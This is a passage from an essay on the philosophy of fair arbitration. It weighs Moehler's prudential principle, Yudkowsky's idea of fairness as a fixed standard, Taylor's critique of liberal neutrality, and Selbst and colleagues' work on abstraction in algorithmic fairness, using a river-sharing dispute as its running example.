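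This principle comes closer to meeting the requirements than most proposals. It names nobody, treats the parties symmetrically and produces a figure, and each province can see the advantage of avoiding a war. Moehler claims it is the only principle that purely prudent parties could accept.

Messina and Wiens argue that the claim depends on assumptions that prudence alone doesn't justify. In their reconstruction, the parties choose among three principles: one side takes everything, the other side takes everything, or they follow Moehler. A party that could get something by fighting has no reason to accept nothing, so the parties easily settle on Moehler's principle. But these three options leave out most of the alternatives. In the river example, any division that gives the upstream province between 50 and 65 units leaves it no worse off than a war would and also meets the downstream province's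 basic needs. Moehler's principle gives the upstream province 57.5, the middle of that range, but a purely self-interested province would have no reason to prefer that to 64.

Moehler could give up the claim to uniqueness and still have a useful result. Prudence would narrow the options to between 50 and 65, and the arbitrator could then choose within that range openly on moral grounds. But the theory leaves out anyone who would rather fight than compromise on a moral principle. It doesn't cover a community that would defend a sacred river whatever the consequences, or many of the political disputes in which people most need an arbitrator.

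The principle also relies on power instead of culture. The upstream province gets the larger share because it would do better in a war. Rawls thought the same feature of Braithwaite's solution had nothing to do with fairness.

### Fairness as a fixed standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, defends a much simpler idea in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012). He regards fairness as an abstract standard, like number. In his example, three people come across a pie at exactly the same moment, in a place that belongs to nobody. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks each should get a third, and Xannon thinks a fair division would take everyone's ideas about fairness equally into account. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy without hesitation, because he thinks fairness in a case this simple means dividing equally. In his view, Zaire's disagreement doesn't change the standard, just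 as miscounting doesn't change arithmetic.

Yudkowsky thinks Xannon's proposal, though it sounds more respectful, is circular, because fairness can't just be whatever people think is fair. Suppose Xannon's division has to be the average of all three opinions, including Xannon's own. The only solution is halfway between Zaire's proposal and Yancy's, which gives Zaire two-thirds of the pie and the others a sixth each, so Zaire profits by asking for everything. If all three people shared Xannon's view, every division would equal the average of their opinions, so the rule would give no answer. Somebody has to have an independent idea of fairness before anyone can average the ideas.

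Yudkowsky distinguishes three sources of disagreement in harder cases. People may reason badly from a standard they share. For example, if there is only enough pie to keep one of three starving people alive, someone may conclude that fairness still requires splitting it into thirds, when a lottery would be better. People may also be wrong about the facts. Or they may be using the word "fair" for different standards, in which case they simply want different things.

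An arbitrator could use this list. If the provinces disagree because one has overestimated the river's flow, a survey may end the dispute. If they applied the same rule but got different results, someone can check the arithmetic. The list is less helpful when the provinces mean different things by fairness.

One commenter on the post replied that by "fairness" Yancy means splitting a windfall equally by weight, but someone else could mean splitting it according to how much each person wants it. Both standards are precise, and nothing in logic makes the first one the real meaning of the word. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that the word can't mean just anything. Nobody would accept "whatever makes Zaire happiest" as a definition of fairness, and once people fix a definition, they can reason about it as objectively as they reason about prime numbers.

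Both commenters seem to be right. A fixed standard is objective in the sense that its results don't depend on who applies it. But several standards fit the word "fairness", and the arbitrator has to choose one because the provinces have only one river to divide. Mathematicians don't have to make such a choice, since they can study several geometries at once. Calling the chosen standard "fairness" doesn't give the losing side a reason to accept the choice.

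### Liberalism as one culture among others

Many of these proposals ask people to set aside their religion, their ancestry or their place in a community. In *The Politics of Recognition*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor denies that this is neutral. He describes a kind of liberalism that hopes people of all cultures can meet on equal terms once they separate politics from religion and public matters from private ones. He argues that this separation is itself particular to some cultures. On his account, mainstream Islam does not divide politics from religion in the way Western liberals expect, and the division grew out of Christianity. He concludes that liberalism is "the political expression of one range of cultures".

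Taylor's example is the conflict over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, which many Muslims considered blasphemous and which led Iran's leader to call for Rushdie's death. No procedure could be neutral between people who thought the book was protected speech and people who thought its author deserved to die. Similarly, an arbitrator that told both sides of the dispute over religious dress to argue without appealing to God would be accepting a premise that one side rejects.

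The usual reply is that a principle's origin doesn't limit where it is valid, just as people far from India use the number zero. This is correct, but it only partly answers Taylor. He objects to where liberalism came from, but he also thinks it is incompatible with what some people believe now.

Taylor's own position suggests a better reply. He wants liberals to keep their principles and admit to having a "fighting creed". He distinguishes a small set of fundamental rights, such as life, liberty, due process and free speech, from privileges that a society may restrict for good reason. In his view, no cultural difference should affect protection against arbitrary imprisonment, but Quebec, which wants French to survive as a living language, may regulate the language of shop signs, even though its government is then not neutral about which culture should flourish. An arbitrator on this model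 would hold a few rights fixed and let the rest vary. The fixed rights would not be neutral between cultures, but the arbitrator would have far fewer values to defend and could state them openly.

Taylor also thinks that people can widen their standards. Someone who judges an Indian raga by the expectations of European keyboard music will miss what is good about it. After long study, the listener may acquire a way of comparing the two traditions that neither tradition had at the start. Taylor calls this a "fusion of horizons", a term he borrows from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. If it can happen with ideas of justice, people from different cultures could come to share a standard that none of them started with. A fixed algorithm can't do this by applying its rule to more cases, because the rule itself would have to change. Its designers would have to revise it with people from both traditions.

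### What the description leaves out

A rule that works everywhere has to ignore most of what is particular to each place. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) warn that computer scientists get fairness wrong by ignoring these particulars. Programmers learn to value portable code, so they define fairness once and reuse the definition in programs for hiring, lending and criminal justice. But even two courts in the same country may have different fairness problems. The researchers argue that fairness is a property of a whole legal or social system, not of a tool within it.

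The facts that make a case unfair may not appear in the data. An American employer may lawfully dismiss someone for poor work but not because of race, although the person loses the job either way. In the river case, the arbitrator's file may record that the upstream province has used 60 units a year, but not that it built its dams by flooding its neighbour's villages. The rule of past use would still pass the symmetry test, because the test swaps only what the file contains.

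Mathematics also cannot determine which definition of fairness to use. Journalists at ProPublica accused COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, of racial unfairness because its error rates differed between groups. The company that made it answered that its scores were equally accurate for each group. Selbst and colleagues argue that we can tell which measure matters only by looking at the social setting. A false alarm in hiring leads to some extra interviewing, but a false alarm in court can keep a defendant in jail.

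A guarantee can also fail after the algorithm has finished. Suppose a system decides 100 land cases between a majority and a minority community whose claims have equal merit, and awards each community 50. If local officials then reverse 10% of the rulings for the majority and 40% of the rulings for the minority, the majority ends up with 65 cases and the minority with 35, even though the algorithm divided them equally.

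Defenders of a general standard can reply that every judgement leaves things out. Human courts, for example, have rules of evidence that exclude some true and relevant facts. Selbst and colleagues also keep abstraction, but they recommend widening its boundary so that designers model the officials and institutions around a program as well as the program itself. They accept that a system built this way will fit one setting and won't transfer well to others.

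Hampshire's duty to hear the other side is a partial remedy, because the people who suffered from a missing fact usually know what it is. If the downstream province could add to the file, it would presumably enter the flooding of its villages. The upstream province might deny the flooding, and the arbitrator could investigate. But if the flooding did happen, the arbitrator would still have to decide how many of the 60 units the upstream province should lose because of it, and neither the hearing nor the symmetry equation determines that number.
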